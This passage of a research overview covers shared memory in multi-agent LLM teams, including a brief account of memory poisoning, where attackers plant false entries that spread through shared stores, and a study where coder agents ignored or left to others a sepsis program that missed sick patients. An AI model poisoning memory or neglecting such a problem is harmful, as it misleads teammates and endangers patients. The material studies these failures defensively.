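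Up to 96.0% of the agents without such instructions accepted the claim by the end. When the promoters stopped, acceptance hardly fell, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Acceptance was also high in a version where the persuaded agents never published anything. Corrections aimed at the specific claim worked better than general precautions, and reduced acceptance from 84.4% to 27.8% at best. For the supplier team, this suggests that someone has to fix B's reading of the page and also find the budget, the summary and any private notes that repeat the old price.

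Attackers can plant false entries, a tactic researchers call memory poisoning. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how these entries can spread through messages, shared stores and files. The same controls apply, but a source label gives little protection if a dishonest writer can choose it.

### When an error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, give a condition for an error to start growing in a team that exchanges messages:

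β · ρ(A) > δ

Here β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from one other agent in a round, and δ is the chance that it drops the error. The matrix A records which agents read which others, and its spectral radius, ρ(A), is larger when the agents are more densely connected. If all n agents read one another, as they might through a shared store, ρ(A) is n − 1.

For teams without a central agent, Xie and colleagues estimated the rate at which agents adopt an error (β) at 0.37 and the rate at which they drop it (δ) at 0.025, and the error eventually reached 98% of the agents. An error spreads at first if β times the number of other agents each one reads is greater than δ. With five agents who all read one another, that product would be 0.37 × 4 = 1.48. Since δ can't exceed 1, the error would spread at first even if agents dropped it after every round. Lowering β by checking claims before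 using them is therefore more promising than relying on agents to change their minds later. The researchers' remedy tracks the origin of each claim and intervenes when an error starts to spread. It stopped the error from taking hold in at least 89% of runs.

### What an entry should record

The line "31: €3.58" says nothing about its origin. A fuller record might look like this after B's correction:

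| Field | Contents | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Value | €3.58 per bracket | The fact itself |
| Writer | Agent B | Shows who to ask, and which entries may share the mistake |
| Source | Saved copy of supplier 31's page | Lets another agent check the price |
| Time | 7 December, 09:14 | Shows how old the reading is |
| Namespace | Purchasing team | Separates it from other teams' entries |
| Permissions | Team can read, B can write | Limits who sees and changes it |
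| Status | Outdated, replaced by entry 212 | Leads to the current price |

A namespace is a separate area of a store with its own keys, so giving each agent its own namespace prevents key collisions like the one over "eighth_term". A team namespace holds what the team's members share, and other teams may have no access to it.

Keeping the old price and marking it as outdated is usually better than deleting it, because an agent can then see why the budget contains €3.58. If A, C and D opened the entry before B corrected it, a program can use a log of reads to notify all three. But if C copied the price without linking its budget line to the entry, nobody will know which line to change.

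Saving the original page can limit the damage from an incorrect memory record. *MemDoctor* (2026) tested this by distorting records in a single agent's memory. Wrong answers rose by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, compared with 10 points when another record or a saved image still supported the right answer.

### Four failures in a shared memory service

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways a shared memory can fail. In unauthorised leakage, an agent reads something it has no right to see. In stale propagation, an update doesn't reach the agents that need it. In contradiction persistence, conflicting entries stay side by side, and in provenance collapse, nobody can trace an entry to its origin.

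The company that built MemClaw, a commercial memory service, tested it with its own program, ArgusFleet. The test was therefore not independent, though the company published its logs and reported several failures.

| Failure | Mechanism | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | Access rules for agents, teams and customers | 24 agents look for eight secrets | Search returned the secret in 72 of 164 forbidden cases |
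| Stale propagation | New entries become searchable as soon as the write finishes | Teammates search for 40 new facts | 117 of 120 attempts succeeded |
| Contradiction persistence | A new value marks the old one as outdated | 200 pairs of conflicting writes | It resolved all 90 pairs in which both writes got in |
| Provenance collapse | Entries record their writer and parent entry | Trace 50 chains of four entries | All 50 were complete and correct |

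The leakage test had four teams of six agents. One agent in each team wrote one secret for the team and one for itself, then every agent searched for every secret. The searches used a key valid for the whole customer account, plus a filter for the agent's team, but the filter evidently let a lot through.

Agents could also fetch an entry directly by its ID number, and MemClaw then checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer. An agent at a low trust level could therefore open another team's entry, which broke the service's rules. The company fixed this a day later. In a retest, agents at that level failed to open such entries in all 36 attempts, while agents at a higher level, which had permission, succeeded in all 36. The retest didn't cover search.

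In the speed test, new facts took a median of only 0.83 seconds to appear, about as long as one search. MemClaw keeps this delay short by processing each write before confirming it, so the writer waits instead of the reader. Under heavier load, the slowest 1% of writes took over 19 seconds. The test measured how fast new facts appear, but an agent can still act on an old price that is already in its prompt.

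MemClaw finds contradictions by storing each fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as "supplier 31, price, €3.58". A later entry with a different value for the same property replaces the earlier one. However, a filter that removes near-duplicates runs before this comparison, and it rejected 206 of the 400 writes. Such a filter could discard the correction "Supplier 31 charges €3.85" because it is almost the same text as "Supplier 31 charges €3.58". Margalit and colleagues suggest looking for contradictions first. They attribute some of the rejections to repetitive test sentences but couldn't say how many.

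Preferring the newer entry is also only a rule of thumb. If B had read the page correctly last week and misread it today, the service would mark the correct price as outdated.

MemClaw's perfect score on provenance shows that the service keeps the links it receives, but the program in the test supplied every link, which real agents may not do. Li and colleagues told their agents to declare any shared entry that a claim relied on, but most of the false statements from the Llama agents restated earlier ones without citing anything. A store could instead automatically record which entries an agent had opened before each write. That would list too many possible sources, but it wouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation.

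### Team Memory and the missing correction process

In August 2026, Tencent released a beta of Team Memory, which extends the company's Agent Memory system to groups. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes four levels of visibility. An entry can be private, open to the team, restricted to certain users, roles or agents, or assigned to one agent. New entries are private by default. The system also tracks each entry's owner, version and status.

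But Kerner found nothing in the documentation about correcting or expiring a fact that other agents have already used, or about settling a disagreement between two agents' memories. In the supplier example, Team Memory's permissions could control who reads the €3.58 figure, and its version history could show that B later changed it, but the documentation describes no procedure for updating C's budget to match.

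*Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise argues that access control does not solve these problems. It proposes that a person or an explicit procedure should make the final decision when entries conflict, but presents this as a design to test.

### Permissions in Collaborative Memory

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a store for several people who share a set of agents but have different access rights. It has a private tier for each user and a shared tier. Every entry permanently records when it was created, who contributed it, which agents worked on it and which resources they used.

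When user u asks agent a for something at time t, the agent can draw on these entries:

M(u, a, t) = {m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t)}

An agent may read a shared memory entry on a user's behalf only if two conditions hold. The user must currently be allowed to use every agent that contributed to the entry, and the reading agent must currently be allowed to access every resource the entry draws on.

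Suppose agent B finds a discount from supplier 31 in the contracts database and saves it in the shared tier. A buyer then asks agent A for the lowest price. A can use B's entry only if the buyer has permission to use B and A has permission to open the contracts database. If A later loses access to the database, it also loses access to the entry, even though B had already shared it.

In one test, five users asked six agents questions about news articles, and each agent had access to one subject area. When half of the questions overlapped between users, sharing memory reduced calls to the article collections by up to 61%, and average accuracy stayed above 90%. In another test, the researchers gradually gave users access to more agents and then took it away. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and agents used only the resources they had permission for.

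The users were simulated, and the second result partly reflects the agents' loss of the source material itself, so it doesn't isolate the harm from hiding memories. Rezazadeh and colleagues also warn that a language model can break a policy it is supposed to apply, such as removing confidential details before saving an entry. A permission check in ordinary code is more dependable. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* reports tests in which using separate stores, or checking who owned each entry, stopped one user's information from reaching another.

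### The cost of strict controls

If finance keeps supplier 31's discount in its own namespace, A may confidently recommend supplier 12 without knowing about the discount. Since its repair, MemClaw answers a forbidden request with "not found", so an agent can't learn that the entry exists. This is sensible for security, but it also means A can't tell a hidden discount from no discount.

MemClaw's search also missed 4 of the 28 secrets that agents had a right to see, so a store can both leak and withhold information. *GateMem* (2026) tested shared memories at 2,218 points in 91 long exchanges between several people. It found a consistent tension between giving useful answers, respecting access rights and deleting information on request.

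Checking entries before saving them takes work too. On 120 candidate entries from Qi and colleagues' own projects, GovMem let through few false ones, but it sent 69% of all candidates to a person and accepted only 45% of the good ones by itself. Sending a person every claim that lacked independent support was about as safe and meant reviewing only 49% of candidates. Even that much review would be excessive for a price that any agent can look up again in seconds, but it makes more sense for an order that the company can't cancel.

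Some measures require far fewer resources. Becker and colleagues added one sentence warning agents that their information might be unreliable. This recovered up to 18 percentage points of accuracy when agents voted, and did no significant harm when the information was true.

Agents that aren't allowed to change an entry can still read it. If only B can change the prices for suppliers 21 to 40, A can still use them. But if the table lists €3.58 for supplier 31 and A sees €3.85 on the supplier's page, A can't replace the entry, so the table needs a place where A can post a conflicting price. Li and colleagues' results suggest that this would help even before anyone settles the dispute, because their models were far less likely to repeat a false entry when a true one appeared next to it.

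## When shared memory improves a team's results

It takes time and tokens to read other agents' entries, check them and control who sees them. A shared store is worth this overhead only if the same agents do better with it than without it. Many reports of success don't show this. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), for example, four agents with a common workspace wrote a program for making toast that scored 92.2% after 4.9 hours, while a single agent took 13.7 hours to reach 63.3%. But four agents without a common workspace might also have beaten the single agent.

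### A fair comparison

Suppose the company has a million tokens to spend on its supplier search. It could give them all to one agent or split them equally among four. The four could work separately, send one another messages or use a shared price table. Every version should use the same model and tools, and tokens spent reading other agents' work should count towards the million.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
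|---|---|
| One agent and several separate agents | The value of working in parallel |
| Separate agents and agents that exchange messages | The value of communicating |
| Agents with private stores and agents with a shared one | The value of seeing one another's entries |
| Agents that exchange messages and agents with a shared store | The value of keeping information where any agent can look it up later |

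Abrahamsson and colleagues compared private and shared stores on a task that was impossible without sharing, so they couldn't measure how much a shared store helps when each agent could do the task alone.

The experimenter also needs a rule for turning the separate agents' answers into one. If a test can score the answers, keeping the best one is usually fair. Joining them makes separate agents look worse than they are.

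### Teams that exchange messages

The broadest comparison comes from Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested nine models on six benchmarks, with a single agent and four kinds of team, for a total of 260 combinations. The agents communicated by messages, so the study covers every version in the supplier example except the shared table. On three of the benchmarks, the teams' success rates changed as follows relative to the single agent's:

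| Task | Single agent | Separate agents | Debate | Orchestrator | Orchestrator and peer messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +75% | +81% | +73% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −5% | −3% | −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −42% | −50% | −39% |

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents, since one can read company filings while another reads the news. Most of the gain came from this parallel work, which raised the success rate from 34.9% to about 55%. Adding an orchestrator raised it to 63.1%. Crafting an item, by contrast, is often a short sequence of looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting. The teams invented extra jobs for it, such as having one agent check an inventory that every agent could already see.

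Kim and colleagues say they gave every structure the same number of tokens, about 4,800 per trial. The single agent averaged 7.2 turns and the team with both an orchestrator and peer messages averaged 44.3, which would leave about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the team. But Kim and colleagues also report that the single agent had five times as many successes per token as that team, although their overall success rates were almost the same (46.6% and 45.2%). With equal budgets, those rates would give almost the same number of successes per token, so it isn't clear that the budgets were equal. The separate agents were also at a disadvantage because the program joined their answers without comparing them.

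Teams tended to help less when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best because it is based on six benchmarks.

In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 forecast 100 events from the prediction market Polymarket. They kept the model, tools and basic prompt the same and varied how the agents worked together. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one that always forecasts 50% scores 0.25.

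| Structure | Brier score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Three stages in sequence | 0.153 | 55,253 |
| Separate agents, forecasts combined | 0.159 | 15,362 |
| Planner with specialists | 0.162 | 49,215 |
| Debate | 0.170 | 36,015 |
| Revising until agents agree | 0.181 | 15,113 |

No structure beat the market price, which scored 0.152. None of the ten differences between structures was statistically significant in a paired t-test.

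The paper's introduction says the token budget per question was constant, but the methods section says the researchers deliberately let it vary, and the highest average is 3.7 times the lowest. The paper also says no run reached the safety limit of 12,000 tokens per question, which is inconsistent with averages of 15,000 and above. The study didn't test a single agent or a shared store, so it can't show how either would have performed.

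The debating agents used more than twice as many tokens as separate ones and did no better. Web search was off and every agent could look up the same market data, so a message could offer another opinion about the data but hardly any new facts. By contrast, B's message that supplier 31 charges €3.85 gives A a price it hasn't seen.

### Park and colleagues' common directory

Agents that explore different things have more to tell one another. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents that shared a directory against the best of the same number of agents working separately. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of small grid games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules, the goal and the controls by trying things.

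Each agent in a team had its own context and scratch folder. A shared directory held an append-only log, along with lists of scores, adopted approaches and evidence against those approaches. An agent began by claiming a numbered slot and declaring an approach different from those already claimed. It could switch to another agent's approach after seeing clearly better results, but was supposed to keep one variation of its own.

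To estimate how separate agents would do, the researchers ran one agent 64 times on each game. If s of n runs succeed, the chance that at least one of k runs drawn from them succeeds is

best@k = 1 − C(n − s, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. On one game, FT09, six of the 64 runs succeeded. That gives 25.9% for three separate agents and 39.9% for five. Teams of three solved it 90% of the time, and teams of five did so every time.

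These are the averages over all 25 games with Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Agents | Best of separate agents | Team | Separate agents needed to match the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.4% | 4.6% | 13 |
| 5 | 2.2% | 8.0% | 33 |

The difference for teams of five comes from only four games, but on some of those it is too large to be luck. No single agent solved the game LP85 in 64 runs, while teams of five solved it in 65% of 20 runs. Even if a single agent's true success rate were 4.7%, about the highest that 64 failures make plausible, five separate agents would succeed only 21% of the time. (Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra find ARC-AGI-3 easy, which is why Park and colleagues used an older one.)

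Each agent in a team had the same resources as a separate agent, but the teams used nearly twice as many output tokens. The extra tokens don't account for the teams' advantage, since separate agents would have needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three to match its results, and 4.9 times as many as a team of five. Separate agents did better up to about 400,000 output tokens per agent. A team has to use tokens on reading and posting before its agents have found much worth sharing.

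The advantage also appeared in a longer task. Four GPT-5.6 Sol agents spent 96 hours shrinking a program that recognises handwritten digits, while keeping its accuracy at 99.4% or higher. The best team got it down to 1,957 bytes, compared with 3,160 for the best separate agent and 2,461 for the best human solution. In this task and the games, agents could check whether an idea worked. They often couldn't on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and a team of two did no better there than two separate agents.

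The directory held messages, files and scores together, so the study can't show which of them helped. The request to choose different approaches may also have helped, since agents working separately couldn't see which approaches others had claimed.

### Ten agents and a forum

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, come closer to testing a shared store by itself. Each agent worked for 12 hours in its own sandbox. Agents in a team could also post and read notes on a forum, but they had no roles, manager or assigned work. The 12 tasks ranged from speeding up code for graphics chips to writing formal proofs, and an automatic scorer could check every attempt.

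With Qwen3.8-27B, the average team of ten beat the best of ten separate agents on eight of the tasks. On one, classifying the nodes of a graph, the average team scored 79.0 and the best separate agent scored 69.1. The forum seems to be the main reason, since both groups had ten agents for the same number of hours. However, Wang and colleagues didn't match the number of tokens used, so agents in a team may have used more or fewer than separate ones.

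A larger team wasn't always better. The researchers compared different ways of using 100 agents and found that ten teams of ten, keeping only the best team's result, beat one team of 100 by 8% to 30% on all four tasks where they tried it. They explain this with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent tries is

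μ + σ · a(N)

where a(N) is 0 for one try, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On the graph task, a separate agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and a team of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best scores are therefore:

- 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7 for 100 separate agents
- 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1 for ten teams of ten

One team of 100 gets only one try, so it would need a higher average to compete. The model predicted that the ten teams would beat the separate agents by 13%, and the measured difference was 17%. It correctly predicted the winner on nine of the 12 tasks.

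Sharing can also reduce the variety of ideas in a team. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team catch up, but it can leave a large one working on variations of a single idea. Teams of 100 had lower average scores than teams of 64 on all four tasks, although there were few runs, and the forum's index in these teams listed only new and unread posts.

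In another version, the researchers replaced the forum with a manager agent that assigned work and collected reports. On three tasks, these teams did worse than both the forum teams and agents working separately, because workers had to wait for the manager and could learn of each other's findings only through it. But Cursor's engineers got better results after adding planners. Their agents were building different parts of one program, while Wang and colleagues' agents were all looking for the best solution to the same problem.

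Wang and colleagues also compared adding a second agent and a forum with letting one agent work for longer. On the graph task, extending an agent's session from six to 12 hours raised its average score by 0.7 points. Using the extra six hours for a second agent and a forum raised it by 5.4 points, although some of that gain comes from having two attempts.

### Duplicate work and unread notes

Agents that share memory can avoid repeating each other's experiments. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes six agents trying to improve the training of a small language model. When the researchers removed all messages and shared files, five of the six agents independently found the same first improvement, which was to halve the batch size. These duplicates took up about a third of their 50 experiments. The full system ran for longer, so the final scores aren't directly comparable.

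Agents can't see from a shared record of finished work what others are about to do. In a run described in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), agents could see one another's attempts and notes, but two of them still built the same two features within 13 minutes. With the first feature, neither attempt was visible yet. With the second, one agent had announced its plan in a note, but the other would have seen it only by reopening the note. A lock on each task would probably have worked better.

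Agents may also need a prompt before they share. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents training language models read one another's files 37 times in the first 15.8 hours but wrote no notes for their teammates. After they received a notice about sharing, each wrote a note within minutes, and one fetched a teammate's model 56 seconds after the notice. Of the last 32 models they tested, 28 built on training by all four agents. The study had no comparison group, so it shows how quickly habits can change but not how much the sharing improved the models.

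### The Memory Curse

More shared history can make agents cooperate less when their interests partly conflict. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, had copies of the same model play four games for up to 500 rounds:

- In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects.
- In the Public Goods Game, three players decide whether to contribute to a common pot. Each averages 1.5 points per round if everyone contributes and 1.0 if nobody does.
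- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each claim an amount, and the lower claim earns a bonus.
- In the Trust Game, one player can entrust something of value to another, who may or may not repay the trust.

Before each choice, the program showed every agent the same record of past moves. Liu and colleagues varied the length of this record from 0 to 80 rounds. They tested seven open models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-OSS-120B, with three runs for each setting. In the prompt, they asked the agents to maximise their long-term rewards and told them there was a high chance, such as 99%, of another round.

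A short record usually helped. With none, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 36% of its choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and with one round it always cooperated. Longer records often had the opposite effect, as these cooperation rates show:

| Game and model | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Public Goods, GPT-OSS-120B | 75.4% | 23.1% | 4.0% |
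| Public Goods, Llama-3.3-70B | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Traveler's Dilemma, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 31.8% | 9.5% |
| Trust Game, Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game as showing the curse, including some with very small declines, such as Mistral in the Trust Game.

They argue that a long record keeps old defections in the prompt, where they encourage further defection. To test this, they kept the record at 80 rounds but replaced 78 of them with invented rounds in which everyone cooperated. Cooperation in the Trust Game rose substantially in all five models they tried, so prompt length can't be the whole explanation. But a player that believes its partner has cooperated 78 times has a good reason to cooperate, so the test doesn't show that the original response was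 a mistake.

The models' written reasoning gives some further evidence. With longer records, agents wrote less about future benefits and mutual trust but mentioned risk and betrayal about as often. Reasoning before answering sometimes reduced cooperation. With 80 rounds of the Trust Game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 6.9% of the time when it reasoned first and 100% when it answered immediately.

The researchers also trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds of history, its cooperation rate rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, which it hadn't trained on. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate as well as to think ahead.

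The agents on the supplier team share a goal. B gains nothing if A recommends the wrong supplier, so A has no reason to punish B for an old mistake, and the fall in cooperation shouldn't carry over directly. That result is more relevant to agents that represent different companies or compete for a limited budget. Old entries may still influence the supplier team's decisions. For example, a history containing ten of B's past errors might lead A to ignore a correct price, though none of these games tests that. In the naming games, where agents did share a goal, remembering more old choices also made agreement harder.

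### Aligning AI Teams

A team with a common goal and a shared workspace can still fail to act on a problem its members could have found. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was meant to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. With 28 cases among the 100 test patients, catching 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to favour one goal over the other.

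Each team had a project manager and eight coders, with each coder responsible for one part of the program. They shared a workspace but couldn't message one another directly. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of cases the team's program caught was about 59 percentage points lower than the share the single agent's program caught. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.6 and only about one point with Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap.

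The researchers then changed the team in several ways. These are the estimated gains on the sepsis task, averaged across five models:

| Change to the team | More cases caught (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 |
| One coder put in charge of safety | 26.4 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 |

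The gain from group chat wasn't statistically significant. Chat helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, but not reliably across models and tasks. The document alone gave a modest and inconsistent improvement. Combining the document with a safety lead was the most reliable choice, although on the recommender it only partly closed the gap with Opus 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Coders in a team were less likely to run the whole program on real data, so they were less likely to notice that it missed sick patients. When they did notice, they were more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else. The chat let coders report problems, but it didn't make anyone responsible for testing the finished program. The safety lead had that responsibility and permission to change any file.

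The document seems to have made agents more cautious in their own parts of the program, but it didn't make them test more often. The manager sent the document to the coders with their tasks, so they didn't have to look for it in the workspace.

This explanation calls for some caution because another Claude model labelled the agents' behaviour knowing each run's final result, and because the same behaviour explained much less of the gap on the recommender. But the team's difficulty clearly wasn't a lack of shared files. In the supplier example, all four agents might read a note that supplier 31's price looks wrong, and each might assume that another will check it.

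### Sharing a model's internal cache

In all of these teams, agents share text. They could also share some of the numbers that a model computes while reading. For every token, a model computes sets of numbers called keys and values and keeps them in a cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. If agent A passed its cache to another copy of the same model, that copy could continue from A's material without reading it.

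Sharing activations, the numbers a model computes as it runs, could save time and preserve details that a summary would leave out. Kim and colleagues suggest that it could avoid some of the overhead of exchanging text, but they didn't test it. It could raise or lower accuracy, because the receiving agent would get the sender's mistakes and irrelevant material along with the useful details.

A cache takes up far more space than text. If a model has 64 layers and stores eight keys and eight values per layer for each token, with 128 two-byte numbers in each key or value, its cache takes up about 262 kilobytes per token. A 300-token post would then take up about 79 megabytes, compared with just over one kilobyte as text. Models with different weights generally can't use one another's caches without translation, but any of them can read text such as "31: €3.85".

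People can also read that line, search for a wrong price, correct it and see who wrote it, but they can't do this with a cache. If the program also saves the original text, it can recompute the cache to check that the two match, but this repeats the computation that sharing was meant to avoid. If the cache includes intermediate steps that the model never wrote out as text, there may be nothing to check it against.

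*Beyond Text-Passing* proposes a different replacement for messages: a shared model of the world with defined fields and rules, and a record of what depends on what. People could inspect this more easily than a cache, but the paper presents only a design, without measurements.
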